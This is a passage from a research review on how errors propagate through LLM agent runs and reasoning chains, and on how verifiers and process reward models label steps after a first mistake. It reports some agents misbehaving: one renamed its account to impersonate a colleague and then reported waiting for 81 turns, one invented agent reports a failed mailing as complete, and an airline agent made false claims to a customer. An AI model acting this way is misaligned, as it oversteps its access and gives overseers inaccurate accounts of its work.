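| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Next step is correct after a wrong step | 59.6% | 41.9% |

A wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, so there is good reason to check the steps after an error carefully. But in software engineering, the step right after an error is still locally correct about 60% of the time, and the flag-all-after rule flags these correct steps too.

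Two errors in a row may also have a common cause, such as a hard task or a weak agent, rather than the first causing the second.

### How long does the effect last?

The paper doesn't calculate what these rates imply for a whole run, but they are enough for a rough attempt. Suppose that only the previous step matters. Let a be the chance that a wrong step follows a correct one, and b the chance that a correct step follows a wrong one. In a long run, the share of wrong steps settles at a/(a + b):

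- software engineering: 0.030/(0.030 + 0.596), or about 5%
- computer use: 0.053/(0.053 + 0.419), or about 11%

Under this two-state model, the effect of an error fades quickly. In software engineering, the chance of a wrong step is 40% one step after an error, 18% after two steps and 10% after three. In computer use, the corresponding chances are 58%, 36% and 24%.

The model's long-run shares of wrong steps match the data well. Rahman and colleagues count 737 wrong steps out of 17,117 in software engineering (4.3%) and 6,257 out of 57,622 in computer use (10.9%). But this match is almost no evidence that the model is right. Every streak of wrong steps has a beginning and, unless the run stops first, an end, so there are about as many switches into error as out of it. The formula must therefore give roughly the observed share, however long the influence of an error lasts.

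The number of wrong steps per run is a better test. The 259 software runs with an error average 2.8 wrong steps each, or about 1.8 after the first, and the 829 computer-use runs average 7.5, or about 6.5 after the first. TRAVERSE, the benchmark the researchers built from their runs, gives average run lengths and first-error positions, which imply roughly 9 and 21 steps after the first error. Over that many steps, the two-state model predicts only about 1.0 and 3.4 further wrong steps, so the actual numbers are nearly double the predictions.

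So errors persist for longer than the model predicts, probably because some runs are more error-prone than others. More than half of the runs in each domain contain no wrong step. If every computer-use run had the same 5.3% risk of an error after each correct step, fewer than one in five runs of average length would be flawless. Accounting for varying run lengths would raise that figure, though probably not to the observed 55%. A first error is therefore a sign that the run is error-prone, and this remains true ten steps later, even if the step just before was correct.

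About 1.8 of the 9 steps in the tail are wrong in software engineering, or a fifth, and about 6.5 of 21 are wrong in computer use, or three in ten. If each flag means that the step itself is wrong, the flag-all-after rule incorrectly flags about 80% of the tail in software engineering and 70% in computer use, even when it starts from the true first error. These shares are approximate because the error counts and tail lengths come from different selections of runs.

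*ReCAPA* (2026) defines a better, direct measure, the "error propagation rate" at lag k. It compares the chance of an error k steps after an earlier error with the chance when there was no earlier error. Rahman and colleagues measure only the effect on the next step.

### Why local labels favour the tail

Counting inherited errors would make the share of wrong steps higher. Under the three-part definition, passive reads are never errors, so an agent that has misdiagnosed a bug may spend ten steps opening irrelevant files, and all ten count as correct. Whether a step is an error also depends on what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible action based on an earlier false result can count as correct.

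*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up, the agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Most of those turns might pass as locally correct, since it is reasonable to check for a reply after sending a question. But a developer would lose very little by flagging all of them, because Turner had never received the question and the checks were useless.

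In runs that fail, early errors may often go uncorrected. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often runs succeed despite an error.

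### Fresh errors, recoveries and failures without a turning point

A later step can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the first error. Rahman and colleagues had a language model sort wrong steps into new errors and consequences of earlier ones. New errors made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last third. Consequences of earlier errors therefore make up a larger share as a run goes on, as the rule assumes, but many late mistakes are still new. The sorting is somewhat uncertain, with a kappa of 0.64 between two judge models.

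Later mistakes also tend to differ in kind from first mistakes. Reasoning and planning faults account for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, account for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A typical bad run seems to start with a reasoning or planning mistake and continue with commands that fail because of it.

Whether agents still solve the task after a first mistake depends heavily on the domain. They did so 72% of the time in software engineering and 19% in computer use, and in the few science runs they mostly failed to recover. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. Software tests can show that an edit was bad and later that the repair worked, while a terminal task often offers nothing comparable. They describe these contrasts as directional because some samples are small.

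Successful runs often contain errors in other settings too. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports process errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that search for and combine information.

In 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, no single step qualified as the mistake, and the run failed because weak decisions accumulated. In software engineering, the figure was 50%. The rule of flagging everything after the first error marks every step in these runs correct, because there is no first error to start from.

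The paper also reports that the last step looks correct in 71% of failed software runs and 88% of failed computer-use runs. It calls these failures silent. The figures appear to include failed runs with no marked mistake, which end on a correct step by definition, so they may be weaker evidence against flagging every step after the first error than they seem.

### Can a model find the first mistake in these runs?

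Everything above relies on human annotators to locate the first error. Rahman and colleagues also asked six frontier models of the time to find it in TRAVERSE, which contains 1,423 of their runs, with the steps numbered. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on flawed software runs, picking the exact step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on flawed computer-use runs, at 32.3%. The best score on the much shorter science runs was 63.2%.

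As a judge, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. About two in five of the software runs it flagged as flawed were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 instead missed about two-thirds of the flawed software runs.

The researchers then trained their own verifier, Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters that reasons through a run and gives every step a verdict. They trained it first on written analyses that agreed with the human labels, then by rewarding its own analyses. On a flawed run, most of the reward was the share of correct steps that Scout marked correct multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it marked wrong. This product is zero if Scout gives every step the same verdict, because one of the two shares is then zero.

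According to the paper, Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, even in science runs, a domain absent from its training data. It also helps choose among several attempts at a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, choosing the attempt Scout rated highest gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. On software tasks, Scout's advantage over the best alternative judge was small, at 78.0% against 77.4%.

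### What happens when researchers plant an error?

To test whether an error causes later errors, researchers take a correct solution, change one step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. Natural runs can't show this because the errors may simply occur together.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in reasoning on questions that Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small Google model, had answered correctly, and collected 21,238 continuations. In 45.3% of them, the model ignored the error and went on with sound reasoning. In 26.9%, it explicitly corrected the error. In 27.8%, it ended with a wrong answer, which Jia and Mu count as error propagation.

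The split between ignoring and correcting is shaky. A language model did the sorting, and when the researchers reworded its instructions, the share of successful continuations that it classed as "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators thought the original wording over-counted corrections. The propagation rate didn't depend on the wording, so it is the figure to trust, and it varied enormously with the task:

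| Wrong answers after a planted error | Grade-school maths | Multiple-choice exams | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The numbers for hard puzzles may be too high, since the annotators found that some answers marked wrong there were right. But a narrower comparison also found that errors propagate more on harder problems. When Jia and Mu planted the same kinds of numerical error in easy word problems and in hard multi-step arithmetic, Gemma's propagation rate rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. A bad step does little damage on easy problems because the model hardly needs its written steps, whereas it relies on them for hard ones. DeepSeek's model, which has special training in reasoning, was the least affected overall, although its results come from a smaller and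 more selective sample.

No single rate of error spread can therefore justify flagging every step after the first error. The assumption that an error ruins the later steps is poor when the task is easy for the model, and much better when the task is near the limit of the model's ability.

The evidence conflicts on whether early or late errors do more harm. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, planted wrong numbers in four-step grade-school math solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when the error was in step 2, 30 when it was in step 3 and 52 when it was in step 4. They call this "late-stage fragility" and suggest that a model becomes committed to its reasoning as it goes along. Their correction method, ASCoT, therefore checks late steps more strictly.

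A simpler possible explanation is that an error in the last step leaves no later steps in which to fix it. The paper's appendix also gives quite different figures for numerical errors, with nearly the same drop at steps 2, 3 and 4 (59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points). The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Jia and Mu found the reverse pattern. Errors planted a quarter of the way through led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three-quarters. They never changed the final step, which may account for part of the disagreement. Their result seems more reliable because it covers many more kinds of task and doesn't have two incompatible sets of figures. More steps follow an early error, so if early errors are more likely to spread, the rule does somewhat better where it flags the most steps.

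### A right answer can follow a wrong tail

These experiments score the final answer, which is an imperfect guide to whether the earlier steps are correct. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. In one example, the reasoning carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave correct answers after flawed reasoning like this in 55% to 78% of cases. If inherited errors count as errors, flagging the steps after the first one is largely justified in these cases, even though the answer is correct.

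Models may also recover more easily from planted errors than from natural ones. When Phan and colleagues planted no errors, the smallest R1 model reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the grade-school problems and then gave the right answer on only about one in nine of those. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these were presumably the harder problems. Still, tests that plant errors in easy problems probably overstate how often models recover.

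### Mistakes that breed unrelated mistakes

An error can also do harm even if no later step uses its result, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong.

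Each turn was scored for local correctness, so a correct addition to a wrong total counted as right. Even so, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the history contained more errors. Larger models were more accurate over long, error-free histories, but their accuracy still fell when the history was full of errors. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

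Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong answers, another wrong answer may be likely. Deleting older turns from the history helped, which fits this explanation. The researchers estimate from existing notes on failed agent runs that something similar occurred in about 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, though they admit that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

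Whole failed attempts have a similar effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models incorrect draft solutions and told them to check the drafts before solving the problem afresh. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 17.5%, but lowered GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts were structurally closer to the faulty draft than attempts made without it.

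Agents sometimes repeat the error itself. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that had just seen a tool call fail. On a large fraction of the test items, the most likely next action was the same failed call, although it hadn't been the most likely action on any item before the failure. Such repetition would produce the streaks of wrong steps that Rahman and colleagues found.

A checker that only traces which steps use the first wrong result would miss mistakes like these. Flagging every step after the first error catches them all, but it also flags the sound steps around them.

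How many correct steps get flagged depends on the structure of the task. In the running-total task, one slip makes practically every later total wrong, even if the later additions are correct. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study similar puzzles, in which a model has to track an exact state through a long series of moves. They too found that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. Even without that effect, a model that loses track of the state at move 12 will usually report the wrong state at every later move. Flagging every step after the first error is then close to right if inherited errors count, but most of the flags could be false alarms if they don't.

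## What happens when the model corrects itself?

The flag-all-after rule suits a solution that goes straight from problem to answer. But reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, may try an idea, notice a mistake, go back and carry on correctly, so right and wrong steps alternate. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small open models and found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from reasoning models, against 3–15% from ordinary ones.

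Yang and colleagues, whose *Beyond the First Error* is about this problem, print a good example. A model has the distances and times of five runners and must name the one with the second-highest average speed. Its solution has 11 steps:

- Steps 1 to 4 set out the data and the method correctly.
- Step 5 gives Briana's speed as 0.625 because the model divides her time by her distance. The right figure is 1.6.
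- Steps 6 and 7 therefore rank Carla second.
- Step 8 rechecks the speeds, divides the wrong way round again and declares the calculations correct.
- Step 9 notices the mistake and corrects it.
- Steps 10 and 11 confirm the new ranking and answer "Briana", which is right.

The rule flags steps 5 to 11. The flags on steps 5 to 8 are right if inherited errors count as errors, but those on steps 9 to 11 are false alarms, including one on the correct answer.

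### Two rules for the steps after an error

Yang and colleagues label the steps after an error with two rules. Under **error propagation**, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under **error cessation**, a step is correct if it corrects the earlier error or introduces a new, error-free approach. In the runners' problem, steps 5 to 8 are therefore wrong and steps 9 to 11 are correct.

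The researchers put the rules into a prompt and had a language model judge every step. The prompt is slightly stricter than the rules in the paper. After an error, the judge must mark a step wrong unless it makes a correction or introduces a new idea, even if it doesn't use the error. The notebooks step in the pens solution would probably fail, although it has nothing to do with the pens. The judge also compares the last step with the reference answer, so a correct answer can pass even if the model never repaired the reasoning behind it.

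Human reviewers accepted 96.3% of the verdicts when OpenAI's o1 was the judge, but only 72.6% when it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% when it was GPT-4o. The reviewers saw each verdict and the reason for it before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Do process reward models recognise a repair?

Before training their own PRM, Yang and colleagues tested three existing ones on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Every step was correct in the first set, while the second contained mistakes that the model later corrected. The table gives the share of solutions that each PRM judged correct.

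| PRM | No errors | Repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

All three did worse on the repaired solutions, two of them much worse. Yang and colleagues connect this to training that concentrates on the first error. That can't fully explain the drop, because the Math-Shepherd method labels every step by sampling continuations, including steps after an error, and its PRM had the largest drop. That PRM also rejected a fifth of the flawless solutions, so it may just handle long chains poorly. Yang and colleagues note that their chains have more and longer steps than the usual training data.

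Whether a rejection is a mistake also depends on what the PRM is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure prefix correctness, a solution with a repaired error should get a low score because it still contains the error.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a PRM that fails by either standard. Qwen3-8B split a logic puzzle into two cases. At step 90 it drew a conclusion that contradicted the assumption of Case 1, and at step 112 it correctly ruled Case 1 out. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best performer in the table above, missed the error at step 90 and flagged the correct retraction at step 112. Case 1 was false, but it was legitimate to assume it while solving the puzzle, so a checker of exploratory reasoning has to distinguish a supposition from a claim.

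Yang and colleagues then tested PRMs on individual steps from 800 solutions. F1 here combines the share of passed steps that were correct with the share of correct steps that passed.

| PRM | Passed steps that were correct | Correct steps that passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 85.0% | 80.6% | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.4% | 97.2% | 0.768 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 64.0% | 96.3% | 0.758 |
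| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 61.3% | 99.4% | 0.758 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 86.3% | 37.6% | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93.6% | 35.1% | 0.512 |

The new PRM is the most balanced. The figures imply that at most about 62% of the steps were correct, so a checker that passed every step would have an F1 of up to 0.76. Three of the older PRMs are hardly better than no checker, including the one trained on PRM800K, whose labels mostly stop at the first error. That PRM passes too many wrong steps, whereas the flag-all-after rule flags too many correct ones.

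The comparison probably favours the new PRM. Its training labels came from a model judge that followed the two rules, and the test labels came from o1 and human annotators. The older PRMs had never learned these rules.

### Are the extra labels worth having?

Labels after the first error could help because the PRM learns something new from them, or merely because they add more training signal. To find out which, Yang and colleagues trained three PRMs. The first learned from every labelled step. The second learned from the same solutions, truncated after the first error. The third also learned from truncated solutions, but was given enough of them to provide as much training signal as the first received. Each PRM then chose the best of several attempts at each problem.

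| Problems solved | All steps | Truncated, same solutions | Truncated, same amount of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, best of 8 | 78.6% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| MATH500, best of 16 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| MATH500, best of 32 | 78.6% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500, best of 64 | 79.2% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024, best of 8 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2024, best of 16 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
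| AIME 2024, best of 32 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2024, best of 64 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

Labelling every step beats truncation in all eight rows when both use the same solutions, but the results are mixed when both get the same amount of signal. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, truncation does worse with 8 attempts, better with 16 and 32, and the same with 64. On the harder AIME 2024 it always does worse, but only by one or two problems out of 30.

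The safest conclusion is that labelling the steps after the first error gets more training data out of each solution, which is useful when solutions are scarce or expensive to generate. It is much less clear that each of these labels is worth more than a label before the error.

Yang and colleagues also didn't test the flag-all-after rule. Both alternatives in their experiment discard the tail, so neither PRM learned from a tail in which every step was marked wrong. On chains with many repairs, such labels would teach a PRM that good corrections are bad, so they would probably do worse than truncation.

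### Most second looks change nothing

Models don't repair all their errors, or even nearly all. If they did, the rule would be useless on long chains. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, studied this with DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 long chains from three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The problems cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning.

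Single steps in these chains are often too small to be worth judging, so He and colleagues had GPT-4 group them into sections, each covering one subtask. A chain has 16 sections on average. For every section, human annotators recorded whether it:

- tried a new strategy
- helped to reach the right answer
- contained an error
- contained reflection, and whether that reflection was correct.

If a section had an error, they also noted the first step where it occurred, explained the error and wrote a correction. This keeps some of the convenience of looking for the first error, but the search restarts in each section, so an error in section 3 doesn't determine the label of section 9.

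About 67.8% of the reflections were useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer, and 27% of the sections were redundant. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers screened for chains that were likely to contain errors. Even so, wrong sections were a minority, so a chain could easily have more correct sections than wrong ones after an early error.

Checkers at the time were poor at finding the wrong sections. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8%, and the best PRM reached 29.2%. When that PRM picked the most suspicious section in a chain, it was right about half the time.

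*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the reflective steps in mathematical reasoning. These steps often made up a third or more of a reasoning chain. In chains from Qwen3-8B, about 40–58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and 85–95% of those rechecks only confirmed it. A phrase like "let me check that" is therefore weak evidence that the model corrected an error.

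Those percentages don't show how many errors the model misses, since it may mostly be rechecking results that were already right. Li and colleagues measured this more directly with ARBOR, which tracks what a model has established and tests each new step against it. They used logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks, where software can check whether a step is valid. When Qwen3-8B derived something that its earlier results didn't allow, its own checks caught the error in under a third of cases on every task.

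Corrections can also be wrong. The model sometimes rejected a line of reasoning that could still have succeeded, and it rarely returned to rejected lines. Between a sixth and a third of its failed attempts had already contained a complete, correct solution. A checker that assumes every correction fixes an error would miss these cases.

The rule looks better if we consider only chains that end in a wrong answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that 89% of 484 such chains contained a "thinking trap", in which the model builds on an early mistake and doesn't recover. The share was 80% for the largest model. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small reasoning model, whose errors often began early and spread through steps that were locally coherent. If steps that inherit an error count as wrong, many of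 the flags on these chains will be right.

Many chains that contain errors still end in a right answer. On MATH500, Nyandwi and colleagues found that reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of the responses where a judge had detected a failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. Not all of these were repairs, because the failures include lucky guesses, which have right answers by definition. On a test of logical reasoning, ordinary models did better, at 24.5% against 11.1% for reasoning models. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks.

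Correcting an error may not remove all of its effects. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took chains with wrong answers, found a branch that the model had abandoned, and had the model continue with and without that branch in its history. For DeepSeek-R1, removing the first abandoned branch raised the success rate from 20.9% to 29.4%, and removing the last one raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. The same removals raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 8 and 11 percentage points. Replacing the branch with a short summary also helped, but less. The steps after a correction therefore deserve a closer look, but these results don't justify marking them all wrong.

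### Why sampling hides a repaired error

Self-correction causes a different problem for labels made by sampling continuations. Hard estimation marks a wrong step as correct if even one continuation fixes the error and reaches the right answer, so the labels become less accurate as models get better at correcting themselves.

The labels also depend on which model does the sampling. When Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions this way, the labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. Sampling for nearly a million steps took about 23,040 hours of computing on A100 chips.

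*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* keeps the sampling but adds a filter. A language model checks whether each successful continuation corrects the step being labelled. Continuations that do are counted as failures for that step, so a step now passes only if at least one continuation reaches the answer without correcting it.

In the pens solution, an attempt that continues from step 2 can reach the right bill only by replacing the wrong cost of 134. The filter counts that successful attempt as a failure, and step 2 is labeled "wrong". The notebooks step still gets credit because it needs no correction. The result for step 4, which adds the notebooks to the wrong cost of the pens, is less clear. Under the prompt, the judge has to decide whether the flaw originated in the current step or was caused by it. This flaw came from step 2, so a judge that reads the prompt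 literally might pass step 4.

The researchers compared the labels with human ones from PRM800K. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the filter raised F1 by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Even with the filter, only 67–69% of the labels matched the human ones.

Some correct steps are still labeled as wrong because every sampled attempt from them happened to fail. To fix these labels, the researchers train a PRM on the filtered labels and use it to score the same steps. They replace a label with the PRM's score if the two differ by more than a threshold, then train the PRM again. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One risk is that a confident mistake by the PRM becomes part of its own training data.

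On ProcessBench, the average F1 for finding the first error rose from 30.4 with plain sampling to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 with both the filter and the retraining. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on far more data, scored 73.5.

In one of the paper's examples, a model looking for the prime factors of 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 times 37, and never corrects the mistake. The PRM trained on plain sampling scores this step 88.9 out of 100, while the final version scores it 35.8 and gives every later step a low score too. Flagging everything after the first error would be right here, since every later step relies on the assumption that 481 is prime. The training solutions came from Qwen2.5 models, which aren't long-reasoning models, so we don't yet know how well the method works on chains with many corrections.

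### Checking only the finished argument

A defender of the rule can reply that it shouldn't be applied to rough work. Every claim in a finished proof has to be correct, and a mathematician who tries a lemma and finds it false leaves it out of the published version. So a checker could remove the exploration first and apply the rule to the final write-up. The pens solution would shrink to 96 pens, 144 for the pens, 20 for the notebooks, 164 in total and 147.60 after the discount. That version contains no errors, so the rule would flag nothing.

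Checking only the final write-up fits prefix correctness well, and it is easy to do when a model writes its private reasoning and final response separately. But a write-up can omit a step that the model never properly established, so the checker would have to count gaps as errors. Anyone who wants to know how the model reached its answer also still has to read the rough work.

None of these studies tests the proposal by comparing false alarms when the flag-all-after rule is applied to a full chain and to its write-up. In a related experiment, *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a large PRM to select 1,000 of about 59,000 examples for training a smaller model, based on either the private reasoning or the final responses alone. The model trained on examples selected by final response scored slightly higher on three of four tests, such as 77.8% instead of 77.0% on MATH500,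 and the same on the fourth. This suggests that the PRM judges polished text a little better, but it was scoring whole examples, not locating a first error.

ARBOR provides more relevant evidence. Li and colleagues traced the chain of results that led to each answer, leaving out unused branches. Most chains behind wrong answers contained a step that the model's earlier results didn't allow, while few chains behind right answers did. An error in the chain is therefore a much better sign of a wrong answer than an error somewhere in the full output. But the method needs tasks where software can represent every state of the reasoning, and Li and colleagues exclude mathematical proof, where the rule is most natural to defend.

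## Is the first error the one that caused the failure?

The person investigating a failed run usually wants to know which step caused the failure. Agents make many harmless mistakes, and the one that ruined the task may come much later than the first. Flagging everything from the first error onwards can therefore wrongly suggest that the first error was responsible.

### Four steps that can all be different

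Suppose an agent has to send a discount code to every customer who placed an order in May, and it can send only one mailing. For each step, the last column gives the chance that the agent would succeed if it made a fresh attempt from the end of that step. The run and its numbers are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the order file | 70% |
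| 2 | Notes that it lists 410 orders (it lists 401), but never uses the number | 70% |
| 3 | Reads that "placed" is the order date and "date" is the delivery date | 70% |
| 4 | Selects the May customers by "date" | 25% |
| 5 | Builds the mailing list | 20% |
| 6 | Writes the message | 20% |
| 7 | Sends the mailing | 0% |
| 8 | Opens the delivery log and sees a customer who ordered in April | 0% |
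| 9 | Reports that the task is complete | 0% |

- The first error is the earliest wrong step. Here it is the miscount in step 2.
- The decisive error is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Here it is the choice of the wrong column in step 4.
- The point of no return is the step after which success is no longer reachable. Until step 7, the agent could still have noticed its mistake and rebuilt the list.
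- The first symptom is the earliest visible sign of the failure, which appears in step 8. In other runs it comes before the point of no return, and the agent still has time to act on it.

The flag-all-after rule flags steps 2 to 9, which include the decisive error. This will always happen if the checker has found the true first error, because the decisive error can't come before it. But step 2 is a harmless miscount, and step 3 is sound. If the checker detects nothing until the first symptom, at step 8, the rule flags only steps 8 and 9 and misses the decisive error.

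### Would correcting the step have saved the run?

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error in a failed run decisive if replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, while keeping everything before it the same, would make the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together.

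This definition also requires the later actions to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, that makes the miscount in step 2 decisive, because the mailing succeeds if the count is corrected and the agent does everything else correctly too. The same is true of almost any first error, so the test would almost always return the first error. To separate harmful errors from harmless ones, the correction must change only the later steps that depended on the mistake. Under that rule, correcting the column changes the mailing list, but correcting the count has no effect.

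This narrower reading also has a problem, because some failures have no decisive error. Suppose the agent had also put an expired code in the message. The mailing would still fail if only the column or only the code were corrected.

Three expert annotators read the logs, looked for mistakes and picked the most severe, without rerunning anything, which is closer to the narrower reading. This took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective.

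They then tested three ways for a language model to find the decisive error:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

The step-by-step procedure searches for the first error, so a model applying it carefully would stop at the miscount. The binary search used here relies only on the model's judgment of each half, unlike OmegaPRM's. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

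Newer scores are much better, though still low. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the whole log, and it found the decisive step in 46.8% of runs from automatically generated systems and 27.6% of runs from a hand-built one. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, reached 47.6% and 34.5% with SOAP, a method that uses a small Qwen model. When they reran the three original procedures with GPT-4o, accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 22.2%. Runs from the automatically generated systems averaged only about nine steps, so a random guess would be right at least one time in nine.

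The earliest harmful error is harder to locate in long logs. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, told model judges to challenge their diagnosis and look for evidence they hadn't read. On 33 runs by research agents, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at locating that error from 18% to 24%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 9% to 15%. On the short Who&When logs, where the judges had already seen most of the evidence, the same instructions often made them abandon a correct answer.

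The definitions are easy to confuse. Raj and colleagues describe a root cause as the first divergence from a correct execution, but label their test set by the first *consequential* error. The mailing agent diverges at step 2 and makes its first consequential error at step 4, so the two definitions give different root causes for the same failure.

### Most errors in a failed run aren't the cause

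In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the "critical failure", which they define as the first unrecoverable failure. Their annotators marked every failure in 170 failed runs, including those the agent later recovered from, then chose the earliest one in the causal chain that the agent did not recover from. "Unrecoverable" is a little too strong, since an agent may fail to recover from a mistake it could have fixed. In the mailing run, the critical failure is step 4, even though success remained possible until step 7.

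The critical failure under this definition can differ from the one labeled in Who&When. In one run that appears in both datasets, the agent in charge recovered from the labeled failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The critical failure came later, when the system made up a file path.

When a failed run contains only one failure, the first failure must be the critical one. AgentRx reports 52 failures in 39 failed runs on retail customer-service tasks, so at least 26 of those runs have only one. The same is true of at least 29 of the 42 runs by an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services. On open-ended web and file tasks, runs average nearly seven failures, and 68% have at least two. The first error is a much safer guess on the customer-service and cloud tasks than on the web and file tasks.

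Qi and colleagues examined what happens to the other errors. In 50 failed runs, their annotators found 381 errors, of which 50 were critical. The other 331 turned out like this:

| What happened to the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent repaired it | 61.9% |
| It persisted to the end | 31.4% |
| Nobody repaired it, but nothing later used it | 6.6% |

Some of these errors came after the critical one, so the table doesn't show how often the *first* error was harmless. The sorting is also uncertain, because the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a step was wrong and only 0.38 on what became of the error.

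TRAJDEBUG is the researchers' tool for finding the critical error among these candidates. A language model looks for steps that contradict the task, the history or themselves, and must quote the evidence. The tool groups repeats of the same error, then checks whether the agent resolved the error and whether it affected the outcome. It keeps unresolved errors that affected the outcome, along with errors that took more than half the run to resolve. A model then chooses the critical error from those that remain.

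One example is a failed run by an airline agent, with steps numbered 0 to 48. At step 9, the agent ignored the customer's preferred flight times, but the next turn still produced a suitable flight. At step 15, it wrongly claimed that travel insurance waives change fees. The critical error came at step 25, when it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline requires the same cabin for every flight in a reservation. Several payments then failed, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. The flag-all-after rule would flag 16 steps before the critical error, including steps in which the agent successfully changed the flights.

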